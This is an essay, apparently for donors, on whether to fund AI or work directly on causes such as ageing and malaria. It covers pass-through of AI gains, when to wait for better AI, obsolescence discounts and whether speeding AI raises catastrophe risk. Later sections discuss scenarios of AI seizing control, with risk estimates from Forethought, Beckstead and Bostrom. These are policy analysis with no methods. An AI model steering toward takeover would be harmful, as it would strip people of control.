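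There are two reasons to be cautious about copying this. First, we are judging it in hindsight. Many scientific databases have presumably never led to anything like AlphaFold, but people rarely write about those. Second, protein structure had a clear measure of success, which Bouatta and colleagues call unusual for a biological problem. Assessors can check a predicted shape as soon as the experimental one is available. Checking whether a treatment slows human ageing could take decades, unless researchers agree on an earlier sign that it is working.

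### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

Some funders are now trying to do deliberately what happened by accident with proteins. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, modelled on CASP. Entrants predict how silencing one gene changes a cell's gene activity. According to Chen, the institute made the data itself: results for 150 silenced genes for training, 50 more for a public leaderboard, and 100 held back for the final ranking. A model that did well could help biologists choose which experiments to run, though scientists still disagree about how feasible a virtual cell is.

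CASP has changed its aim, and its 2026 round concentrates on areas where AI does poorly and success would have practical value, such as how antibodies bind to their targets and how small drug molecules attach to proteins. CASP also tells experimenters that a structure probably isn't a suitable target if the latest AlphaFold can already model it well. The contest still depends on direct work, since experimenters supplied all of the roughly 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds.

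The Future of Life Foundation has funded people rather than data through its 2025 *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*. The fellowship offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, from July to October, to people starting pilot projects on AI tools for coordination and better-informed decisions. The foundation had also funded Cotton-Barratt's work at the time of the Forethought paper, so the fellowship isn't independent evidence that the paper's priorities are right. Twelve weeks is long enough to build a prototype, but whether the fellowship gets a tool to users sooner depends mostly on what happens afterwards.

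Impetus Grants funds longevity research directly, with awards of up to half a million dollars and decisions within three weeks. It has also arranged for the journal *GeroScience* to publish negative results, so that other researchers can learn from failures. Those results could also help train AI, because a model trained only on successful experiments learns little about what doesn't work.

Measured results are scarce, and CASP, the protein prediction contest, has the longest record. Its assessors saw an enormous improvement in predictions of protein complexes in 2022, then signs of a plateau in some important areas in 2024. These scores show how good the methods have become, but not how much time the contest saved. Estimating that would require knowing how fast the methods would have improved without the contest, and there is no comparable case to measure against.

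## How much of AI's progress reaches the cause

A protein shape predicted by AlphaFold helps patients only after someone finds a drug that acts on the protein, tests it, gets it approved and manufactures it. Pass-through depends on how much AI helps with each of these stages. It is often far below one, because AI tends to help most with the early stages, while the speed of the later ones depends on patients, regulators and factories.

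### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI makes one part of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. If that part used to take a share *f* of the total time, the project now takes this fraction of its former time:

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

If a drug needs 4 years of discovery and then 8 years of trials, *f* is one third. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole project takes 8.4 years instead of 12, which is a 1.4-fold speed-up overall. Making discovery a hundred times faster would save only about four more months, and no speed-up of discovery alone can bring the total below 8 years. Halving the length of the trials, with no change to discovery, would also cut the total to 8 years.

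The donor's pass-through instead measures how much earlier patients get the drug if AI arrives a month earlier. If researchers are still looking for the drug when the AI arrives, they do ten ordinary months of work in the extra month, so discovery ends 0.9 months sooner. The eight years of trials that follow delay this gain but don't reduce it, because they also end 0.9 months sooner. In general, if AI speeds up discovery by a factor of *s*, the pass-through is 1 − 1/*s*.

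Three things can reduce pass-through. AI may speed up discovery only a little, and if it makes the work 1.25 times faster, pass-through is 20 per cent. The drug may already be in trials when the AI arrives, leaving no discovery to speed up. Or candidates may already be queuing for trials. If hospitals can run a hundred trials a year and companies have more than a hundred candidates waiting, faster discovery mostly lengthens the queue, and patients gain only if the new candidates are better than the ones they displace.

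A donor can tolerate a slow stage, such as trials, by waiting longer for the result, but a full stage can cancel most of the benefit.

### Problems that need more than invention

Many causes need more than a new drug or device. Researchers who compare charitable causes have proposed a rough framework for judging whether AI could solve a given problem. The first step is to count the things that have to go right in four areas: invention, economics, law and politics, and culture. The more of them a project needs, and the less they depend on one another, the less likely AI is to solve the problem by itself. If a project needs all four and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of going well, the project has a 41 per cent chance of success.

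The next step is to ask how good AI is at each. The framework's proponents are most confident about invention, where AI work has already earned a share of a Nobel Prize, and they expect AI to help with costs too. They are much less sure that it can change laws or habits for the better.

Most of the invention that HIV treatment needs has already happened, and the drugs are extraordinarily good. But many patients in poor countries get them through programmes that depend on foreign governments, and political changes in the United States have removed much of those programmes' money and infrastructure, which a better drug wouldn't restore.

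How much a cause gains from AI also depends on whether AI helps its opponents. Nobody would profit commercially from making malaria harder to treat, so nobody is likely to use AI to counter new malaria drugs, except perhaps someone who wants a weapon. In farming, AI can help producers of meat substitutes, but it can also make factory farms more profitable. When both sides gain, pass-through may be small or even negative, and the outcome depends heavily on how people use the tools.

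The contrast between the two diseases is smaller than it looks. Malaria has no organised opponent, which removes one of several obstacles, but a new malaria drug still needs somebody to pay for it and deliver it, and could end up like the HIV programmes.

The four headings also aren't really independent, which strengthens the case for AI. A one-time vaccine is easier to deliver than a drug taken at every infection, so a better invention can reduce the money and political support a campaign needs. Multiplying a separate probability for each heading would therefore make the problem look harder than it is. The framework is a checklist that its proponents offer tentatively, without weighting the obstacles. It seems most useful for identifying plans that consider only the first heading.

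### Amodei's case for high pass-through

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei grants all these obstacles and explains in detail why he still expects AI to overcome them fairly quickly. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in the answer, but he has also worked as a biologist and is specific about what could hold AI back.

His starting point is an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks we should ask the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five things would still limit it:

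- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them;
- complexity, since some systems are so chaotic that even a vast increase in computing power barely improves prediction;
- constraints from people, including trial regulations, habits and governments;
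- the laws of physics.

Amodei argues that most of these limits loosen with time, because intelligence can be used to reduce them. AI might develop a method that replaces slow animal experiments with cells in a dish, design the instrument that collects the missing data, or help to reform the trial system. In the formula, *f* grows as AI speeds up more of the work. Only the laws of physics are absolute. He therefore expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time.

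He guesses that such AI would speed up progress in biology at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He has in mind AI that plans and directs experiments as the head of a laboratory does, not just software that analyses data. His main evidence is that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in the field. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

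I would put less weight on these examples than Amodei does.

The delay with CRISPR might reflect a shortage of insight, or a shortage of tools or people looking. He also mentions the lack of support for early work on mRNA vaccines. In that case the idea already existed but institutions were slow to back it, and more ideas of the same quality would have faced the same obstacle.

A tenfold speed-up is also a demanding target, because for a single chain of work the formula allows it only if AI can speed up at least nine tenths of the original time. Amodei answers that many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds at once. Ten times as many projects at the same speed would eventually yield ten times as many results, provided there were enough laboratories and trial places. But if trials still took 8 years, only drugs discovered in the first 2 years would reach patients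 within 10 years.

Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much faster trials, which he expects. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller study and gets approved faster, as the Covid vaccines did in about nine months. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, disputes his later suggestion that trials might take about a year, arguing that the biggest barriers to progress "are rarely a lack of intelligence". Trials of ageing treatments may take a long time even if the effect is large, so Amodei hopes for reliable early signs that the treatments work.

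Missing data may be the hardest of these limits to overcome if people neglect it. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Cole Donovan (2025) warns that governments may cut other science because they believe AI will soon make it unnecessary. He overstates when he writes that a superintelligence would need perfect knowledge of the world, since scientists manage with much less. But it would need new observations, and cuts to science remove the instruments and trained people that supply them. A donor who moved money from measurement to AI could therefore reduce how much of AI's progress reaches the cause.

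Amodei is less confident outside biology. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and takes encouragement from the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox. He thinks economic growth is harder because of corruption and weak institutions. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours peace and democracy, since it can also help their opponents.

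He returned to the subject in early 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He still expected AI to spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". A large company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security staff, then explain it to thousands of employees. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach people generally, and fifty years of polio vaccine haven't quite eradicated polio. He also predicted that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval system could process them. This would create the queue described above, the case in which earlier AI helps patients least. He wanted regulators to prepare for it, though he worried more about poor countries, where markets often fail to deliver even existing treatments.

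### From code to software that people use

Most of this is forecasting, but software offers some measurements because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, and studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that complete a task alone.

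A developer saves related changes in a bundle called a commit, submits finished work for colleagues to review, and eventually packages a version for users, called a release. The gains shrink at almost every step. With all three generations of tools, the average developer's output rose by these amounts:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
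| Work submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, so about a sixth of the gain in coding reached the release stage. If the gain is measured in lines of code instead, the share is under 2 per cent. Any estimate of this share therefore depends on which measure of coding output is the starting point.

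The tools weren't assigned at random, and developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make it look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, before most people had such tools, and required both to be active on the matching date. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The researchers found very small effects when they applied the same method to two coding tools that don't use AI, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of the result.

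The percentages are averages over developers, and the gains were larger for those who had been less active. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. So the figures don't mean that the world's programmers now produce 2.8 times as many commits. The estimate for releases also leaves out most of the sample, because it excludes anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. That would include anyone whose first release was possible only because of AI.

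Data from four app stores cover some of that gap. More new apps have appeared since the middle of 2025, with sharp increases in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store but little change on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. Something similar may be happening with books. According to research that Demirer and colleagues cite, language models tripled the number of new titles on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

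Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. How much gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low: extra code is a poor substitute for somebody to check it. If code output grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

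[*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output would rise if code output rose by 1 per cent. If *θ* is one half, ten times as much code gives only 26 per cent more output, and an unlimited amount of code gives hardly any more than that. With an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling would be 1/(1 − *θ*), a result the economist Jones had already derived for whole economies. It has the same form as the limit on the drug project, where infinitely fast discovery makes the whole 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, times as fast.

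The model holds human effort fixed at each later stage, which is probably too pessimistic over several years. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, and AI may also take over some of the reviewing.

Amodei's estimate from early 2026 is consistent with this. He told Patel that AI was writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, but that coding models made the work as a whole perhaps 15 to 20 per cent faster. He thought the figure had been about 5 per cent six months earlier, and he expected it to keep rising. These are an executive's impressions of his own company, but even someone so optimistic about AI put the overall gain far below the share of code.

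Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not carry over to other fields. In medicine, the later stages of research could hold back more of the gain than in software, because a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, while a programmer can test a change in seconds. But less of the gain may be lost between product and user. An effective treatment for a fatal disease has patients waiting for it, while a new app competes for the attention of people who already have plenty of apps. Amodei points out that successful drugs generally get used once they exist.

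### Where to put the money

In the earlier example, the donor could speed up either AI by two months or the treatment itself by half a month. Leaving the dangers aside, the gift to AI is better only if pass-through exceeds 25 per cent. The example assumed 40 per cent, which is enough. Only one sixth of the coding gain reached releases, and pass-through that low would not be enough, although a ratio of outputs isn't strictly the same as a ratio of months.

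The donor can also try to raise pass-through. In the model of software production, a given improvement raises final output more when it comes at a later stage, because fewer stages remain to reduce its effect. A tool that makes trials modestly faster, such as by finding suitable patients in hospital records, might therefore do more for patients than one that makes drug design much faster. This favours speeding up one well-chosen use of AI over speeding up AI in general, which improves the early stages along with everything else and gives the donor no control over which stages benefit.

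Sometimes the best way to help more of AI's progress reach a cause involves no AI. If AI companies are about to produce far more drug candidates than hospitals can test, a donor could fund trial sites and staff training. This is direct work on the cause, and it becomes more valuable as more good candidates await testing.

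## Whether to act now or wait for better AI

A donor who chooses the direct route still has to decide when to start. If AI will soon let scientists do the same work in half the time, a laboratory that opens next year might finish before one that opens today. The donor can use the wait calculation to work out whether it would.

### The starship and the slow computer

In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) asked when a crew should set out for Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres a second the journey would take 12,000 years, and faster ships would overtake the crew on the way. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar flight, quotes an example from the paper in which the attainable speed doubles every 100 years, so people who wait 690 years can make the trip in 100 and arrive after 790. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's figure for the best departure,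 about 635 years from now with a journey of 145 years, which gets the crew there ten years sooner.

Kennedy worried about an "incentive trap", in which nobody ever leaves because every crew expects a later one to overtake it. If there is a best departure date and growth continues as expected, later ships will not overtake a crew that leaves on that date.

Seven years earlier, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and their colleagues had reached the same result for computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that needs less than 26 months on today's machine finishes earliest if it starts today. If it needs 41.2 months, waiting a year to buy a faster computer cuts the running time to 26 months, so the calculation finishes 3.25 months sooner.

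The same formula works for a project that relies on AI. Suppose the project needs *W* months of work at today's speed, and the speed available to a new project doubles every *D* months. If the team waits *t* months before starting, then

**Total time** = *t* + *W* × 2^(−*t*/*D*)

Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest when

2^(*t*/*D*) = *W* × ln 2 / *D*

where ln 2 is about 0.69. At that point one more month of waiting would save exactly one month of work. The work that remains then takes *D*/ln 2 months, or about 1.44 × *D*, however large the project was to begin with. A project that is already shorter than this should start now.

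Suppose a project would take 24 months at today's speed. If speed doubles every 12 months, the team will finish earliest by waiting about 5.7 months before starting. It will then finish about 23 months from now, which saves only about a month and hardly justifies waiting. If speed doubles every 4 months, the best wait is about 8.2 months, and the team will finish about 14 months from now.

### What the result depends on

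In the formula, a project keeps the speed it had on the day it started. That is reasonable for a starship, because the crew's technology stays the same once they leave, as Kennedy (2013) points out, but it is much less reasonable for AI. When Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school applied the wait calculation to AI in his newsletter One Useful Thing, a reader replied that a project already under way can switch to each new model when it comes out.

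If a team can adopt every improvement as soon as it arrives, a later start can only delay the finish. A project that starts today takes *D* × log₂(1 + *W* × ln 2 / *D*) months, where *W* is its length in months at today's speed and *D* is the number of months speed takes to double. The 24-month project takes about 15 months if speed doubles every year, and about 9.5 if it doubles every four months. In both cases the team finishes much sooner than if it had waited.

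AI developers face a version of this choice when they plan a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Epoch AI's *the longest training run* estimates that the best length is under 3 months if developers can't upgrade their hardware during the run, and under 1.2 years if they can. The later *empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that two assumptions behind this analysis were false, though the lengths of past runs were consistent with all of its limits except the shortest.

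A company that builds its operations around one AI system may be able to use only part of the improvement that comes later. In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), faster expected progress can make AI a more attractive investment while also strengthening the case for waiting. If we ignore what the company learns by using AI, this happens when the chance that AI will be worth adopting later is greater than the share of later improvement that an installed system could absorb. If that chance is 80 per cent, faster progress favours waiting when the share is 50 per cent and starting now when it is 90 per cent. A small pilot can be better than either option if its lessons carry over to later systems.

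The formula also assumes that AI speeds up the whole project, which it rarely does. If half of the 24 months is spent growing cells and waiting for ethics approval, AI can shorten only the other 12. If speed doubles every year, 12 months is below the threshold of about 17, so the team should start immediately. If speed doubles every four months, waiting for the optimal time saves 2 months instead of 10.

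Waiting also helps only if progress continues. *Simulations* (2012), which uses the same formula to advise scientists when not to run a calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. A team with a 24-month project might wait 8.2 months because it expects speed to double every four months. If speed doubles only once a year, the team will still finish after about 23 months, slightly sooner than if it had started immediately. If progress stops on the first day, it will finish after 32 months. Kennedy thought a sudden leap in travel technology too unlikely to justify waiting. Some people do expect a sudden leap from AI, and for them a smooth doubling curve may understate the case for waiting.

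### Saving effort rather than time

Much of the advice to wait for better AI is about saving effort. At the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher resolved not to begin any bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now. The researcher suggested assuming that a project's coding time halves every year, then asking why the work has to happen this year if it would take a quarter of the engineering time in two years.

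On that assumption, waiting produces the result sooner only if the coding would take more than about 17 months, and few research papers need that much. A project that would take six months if started now would take a month and a half if started in two years, finishing in month 25.5 instead of month 6. Waiting therefore saves the researcher 4.5 months of work but delays the result by 19.5 months. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the researcher could do with the time, and on who needs the result before then.

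The researcher also judged that half of the papers they worked on in 2024 were mistimed. One studied attacks on models that were already out of date, and would have taken fewer resources and been more relevant in 2026. But writing these papers made the researcher better at research, a benefit that the wait calculation leaves out.

A less drastic plan is to prepare a large project now and carry it out later. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests writing a detailed proposal, then doing other work until AI agents can do most of the engineering. For example, a big project might take a team seven months if it started now. If the team first spent six months on ten small projects, it might then finish the big one in two, only a month later than otherwise. The post also recommends building the necessary software early, because integrating new AI into real projects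 takes time. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on a fairly optimistic case in which AI makes work 3 times as fast for one year and 10 times as fast for the next. That would give 11 extra years of work, but he thought delays and other friction might remove about half of them.

Fast progress in AI can even be a reason to start a project too difficult to finish today. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests doing this with groundbreaking projects, in the hope that more capable agents will complete them. This is sensible if the early work is still usable when the better agents arrive.

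### When it is better to start anyway

Mollick spent much of a decade building games that teach business skills, including one that guides a team through generating ideas. After GPT-4 appeared, he made a simple AI tool that produced a few dozen ideas in minutes, and he wrote with some regret of the earlier work, "We could have waited." But he also says he could never have built the AI version without first learning to make the games. Similarly, a research field that stops for five years to wait for better AI risks losing the people who would know what to ask it and whether to believe its answers.

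Timing also matters when work has to influence a decision. Advice on how to regulate DNA synthesis is little use after the vote, however easily AI could write it by then. Ideas also need time to spread, so the AI safety researcher thought policy work and new research agendas were worth doing early, though only for people with the credibility or contacts to reach an audience in time.

Data that take a long time to gather, such as measurements from ageing tissue, are also worth starting on early. A reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* noted that ageing research consists largely of gathering such data. For a donor interested in ageing, this seems the clearest case for direct work now, and the case is stronger if capable AI will be ready to use the data.

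The post makes a bolder claim about theory, that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research can help, because people can use it to direct future AI researchers, who would otherwise rely more on their own judgement about what to pursue. One critic accepted that a half-finished paper was better than nothing but thought short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful, and suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing. Another reader pointed out that AI would have to pursue the research, which might depend on whether the leaders of AI companies respected it. The case for handing over data is stronger than the case for theory, since data are useful even to someone who rejects the theory that motivated collecting them.

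Finally, people may suffer while a donor waits. The formula gives the earliest finish for a project that does all its good at the end, but a bednet programme does good every month. A charity that pauses for two years can't go back for the children who caught malaria in the meantime. This isn't decisive by itself, because a fixed sum could protect more children later if AI made each net much cheaper to deliver. But much of the money goes on nets and transport, and it is hard to see AI halving those costs soon. (Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence also counts deaths during a delay, and a later section discusses it.)

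Whether waiting makes sense also depends on how many people wait. A commenter on Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine; a $400 home computer could later do it in under two hours. Waiting would have made sense for one person, but if every customer had waited, nobody would have paid for the faster computers. Similarly, a single donor who postpones funding a laboratory won't slow AI down, but if a whole field did so, it would cause the shortages Donovan fears from cuts to science.

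### The obsolescence discount

A project may also stop mattering before it produces results. In July 2025, two researchers advising animal advocates recommended discounting a project's expected value each year for the chance that AI changes the world so much that the project becomes irrelevant. They expected little about the world to be the same by about 2035.

Their example was a promise by McDonald's to use cage-free eggs. If AI transforms the economy, the company might break the promise or cease to exist, or people might stop farming hens. The researchers therefore advised advocates to count only the suffering that such a promise prevents before the transformation, unless they have a specific reason to expect the promise to last longer.

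An estimate of the cost-effectiveness of the charity Anima International's work in Poland had given egg-industry commitments a median relevance of 37 years. The researchers' alternative schedule cut this to 9. If the yearly chance of obsolescence is constant, these medians correspond to about 1.9 and 7.4 per cent a year. The researchers also mention a simple model with a discount of 10 per cent a year. The expected value of a future benefit then shrinks as follows:

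| Yearly discount | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (median 37 years) | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 7.4% (median 9 years) | 68% | 46% | 21% |
| 10% (median 6.6 years) | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If a promise would spare the same number of hens every year, its total expected benefit in the second row is about a quarter of that in the first.

The researchers spent about two days on their memo. They called the alternative schedule oversimplified and did not strongly endorse it, but they felt fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind. The 9-year figure mostly reflects a guess about AI, since no one has data on how egg companies behave after such a transformation.

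A discount of this size heavily penalises slow projects, but a benefit due in five years still keeps more than half its value, so the discount comes nowhere near justifying a pause in all other work until AI has settled. The discount should also vary by project. An egg promise depends on companies and laws staying roughly as they are, whereas a collection of tissue measurements might become more useful as AI improves.

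The discount also applies to waiting. At 10 per cent a year, the six-month coding project keeps 95 per cent of its value if it starts now and 80 per cent if it starts in two years. Waiting therefore reduces the value by about a sixth but saves three quarters of the work. That could be worthwhile for a busy researcher, provided nobody needs the result sooner.

### Planning for early or late AI

The size of the discount depends on when powerful AI arrives, which nobody knows. Ten years before co-writing the Forethought paper on AI tools, Cotton-Barratt argued that people trying to prevent catastrophes should give extra weight to early dates, even unlikely ones. Only those working now can help if the danger comes early, whereas many other people will have had time to work on it if it comes late.

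Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that going from 10 to 100 years of research is about as likely to solve it as going from 100 to 1,000. An extra year of research is then worth less the more research there will be in total. The comparison multiplies three ratios, for which he used the median guesses of colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford:

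- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come early as late;
- work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people can foresee its form better;
- the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The product is 3.3, so by this estimate work for the early case is about three times as valuable as work for the late case. But only five people guessed the last ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, the product falls to about 0.5, and work for the late case is more valuable.

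This model assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model it does, and a 1 per cent increase in the work done so far leads to 1 per cent more work from then on. The late case then comes out ahead by about 1.5 to 1. He thought the truth lay between the two models and tentatively concluded that early scenarios deserved more attention.

A recent post from the newsletter Multiplier applies similar reasoning to someone choosing between a policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. The author estimates that 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI will be made before 2029 and 45 per cent between 2029 and 2036. Starting work now therefore scores 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45, or 63. But the author guesses that work before 2029 has three times the effect,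 because fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer whom to influence. This raises the score for starting now to 90. The author admits that the factor of three may be completely wrong, but on these figures any factor above 1.2 favours starting now.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general preference for focusing on short timelines. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Part of the disagreement is only about labels, because Cotton-Barratt's early period ran until 2035, which Forethought treats as the middle case.

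Forethought grants that early scenarios are neglected and carry a greater risk of AI seizing control from humans. But more time lets people accumulate money, researchers and understanding. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. Timing may also affect how good the future would be if humans kept control. Very early AI might let a few people seize power, and very late AI might give authoritarian governments more influence. Two authors separately estimated that such a future would be about 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Assuming both dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce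 it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so Forethought advises them to plan for dates closer to 2035. For work on improving the future if humans stay in control, it tentatively favours planning for 2045. It warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 case look best. The distinction between people and money seems more reliable than these estimates, because donors can invest money for later but researchers can't save their time.

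All three analyses concern work on AI risk. The argument from neglect applies to ageing or pandemics only if others are likely to put much more money and effort into those causes later. A donor who expects this has a reason to fund the work now, even if AI would make it cheaper in a few years.

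## When the indirect route also speeds up the danger

A donor who funds AI for ageing research may also speed up AI in general, so the problems it causes would arrive sooner. The formula for the indirect route represents this effect as the number of months by which the danger comes forward. That number is probably tiny for a single gift, but it can still matter if each month does enough harm.

### How help for one use reaches the others

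Suppose the donor sets up an institute that trains models on measurements from ageing human tissue. If the institute hires researchers who would otherwise have built general models, it slows general AI slightly. But it may also teach machine learning to biologists, some of whom later join AI companies and speed up general AI.

Methods spread more easily than people do. A better way to learn from small, noisy datasets would help in many fields, and other developers could copy it as soon as the institute published it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt distinguish between tools at the edge of AI progress, such as automated negotiators, and tools that automate research, since automating one field may help to automate another. This gives a donor interested in ageing more reason to worry than one interested in diplomacy, because an AI scientist that can plan biology experiments might also be able to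 plan experiments on AI.

Data collected for one field can also improve general models. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* makes the strong claim that every narrow task contains the general one, so a vastly oversized model trained only to read handwriting could later discuss philosophy if it had read enough handwritten philosophy. That is plausible for data full of human reasoning, but tissue measurements contain no arguments to learn from. The working notes and conversations that researchers might share to help automate their field contain many, so they would probably improve general models more.

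The spillover from commercial success may be the hardest to control. A profitable drug designed by AI would attract investors to AI companies, which would spend part of the money on chips. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers faster hardware progress probably bad because it makes powerful AI arrive sooner and lets developers rely on brute force with less understanding. It also leaves more spare hardware for a new AI to expand into, which gives people less time to respond. He thinks the person-affecting view favours speed, because people alive now will otherwise die before advanced technology can save them. But the guide adds that people who hold this view also have much more to lose in a catastrophe if they have a fair chance of living a very long time.

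Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept the risk of speeding up AI for uses they have chosen carefully. They expect something like a negotiation tool to have very little net effect on when powerful AI arrives, because the excitement it creates would speed up AI development but it would also draw away talent. For uses with larger effects, they would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI came later. They argue that some uses will be worth it however bad someone thinks faster AI is, but they don't estimate the harm from any particular use.

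The harm from speeding up AI can be roughly estimated. Suppose a gift adds one part in 100,000 to a year of the world's work on AI, and brings AI forward by the same fraction of a year, or about five minutes. In Beckstead's illustration, losing a year of safety research added 0.125 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Losing five minutes would then add about 1 in 80 million, which in a world of 8 billion people is an expected loss of about 100 lives. This leaves out the other risks that earlier AI would reduce in his model. A dataset that brought forward a treatment for a major disease by even one day would probably save more people than that, but a chatbot that nobody uses would not.

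### Whole brain emulation and technology coupling

The indirect route speeds up the danger more when a safer technology and a more dangerous one depend on the same research. Bostrom calls such a link a technology coupling, and his main example in *Superintelligence* is about copies of human brains.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares three ways of reaching human-level AI. Developers could design it from the ground up, base it loosely on the principles of the brain (neuromorphic AI), or copy a particular person's brain into a computer (whole brain emulation). Some people have hoped that emulations would be the safest of the three, since they would start out as people.

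Bostrom first questions whether a push for emulation would produce emulation. Researchers will understand parts of the brain before they can copy a whole one, and those parts may be enough to build neuromorphic AI. He considers neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. It would be messier than designed AI and, unlike an emulation, wouldn't have the values of any actual person.

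Bostrom then asks whether emulation would be safer if it did come first. People know roughly how human minds behave, but not how a modified copy would. Emulations might inherit human values, but this may require a more exact copy than employers need for useful work, and humans are often not very nice. The change might also come more slowly, giving people more time to control it. Bostrom isn't sure it would, and a slower change makes it more likely that several competing powers emerge, which he thinks is bad.

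Even if emulation started safely, the danger would remain, because somebody might build designed AI later. Bostrom expects this second transition to be less abrupt, since the emulations would already be numerous and fast, and he thinks smarter emulations might control the new AI better than we could. But humanity would have to survive both transitions. He concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk from the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear.

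To decide whether to promote emulation, a reader would have to estimate how likely each technology is to come first, with and without the push, and how likely each is to end in catastrophe. If designed AI is the alternative, the push reduces the risk when

**extra chance of emulation × (risk from designed AI − risk from emulation) > extra chance of neuromorphic AI × (risk from neuromorphic AI − risk from designed AI)**

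Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20 per cent if designed AI comes first and 30 per cent if neuromorphic AI does. If emulation comes first, the risk is 5 per cent in the first transition and 12 per cent in the second, or 16.4 per cent in total. Compared with designed AI coming first, emulation lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points and neuromorphic AI raises it by 10. Pushing for emulation is therefore worthwhile only if it adds nearly three times as much to emulation's chance of coming first as to neuromorphic AI's. If the second transition were as dangerous as building designed AI today, the total risk for emulation would be 24 per cent, and pushing for it would be a mistake even if doing so didn't also speed up neuromorphic AI.

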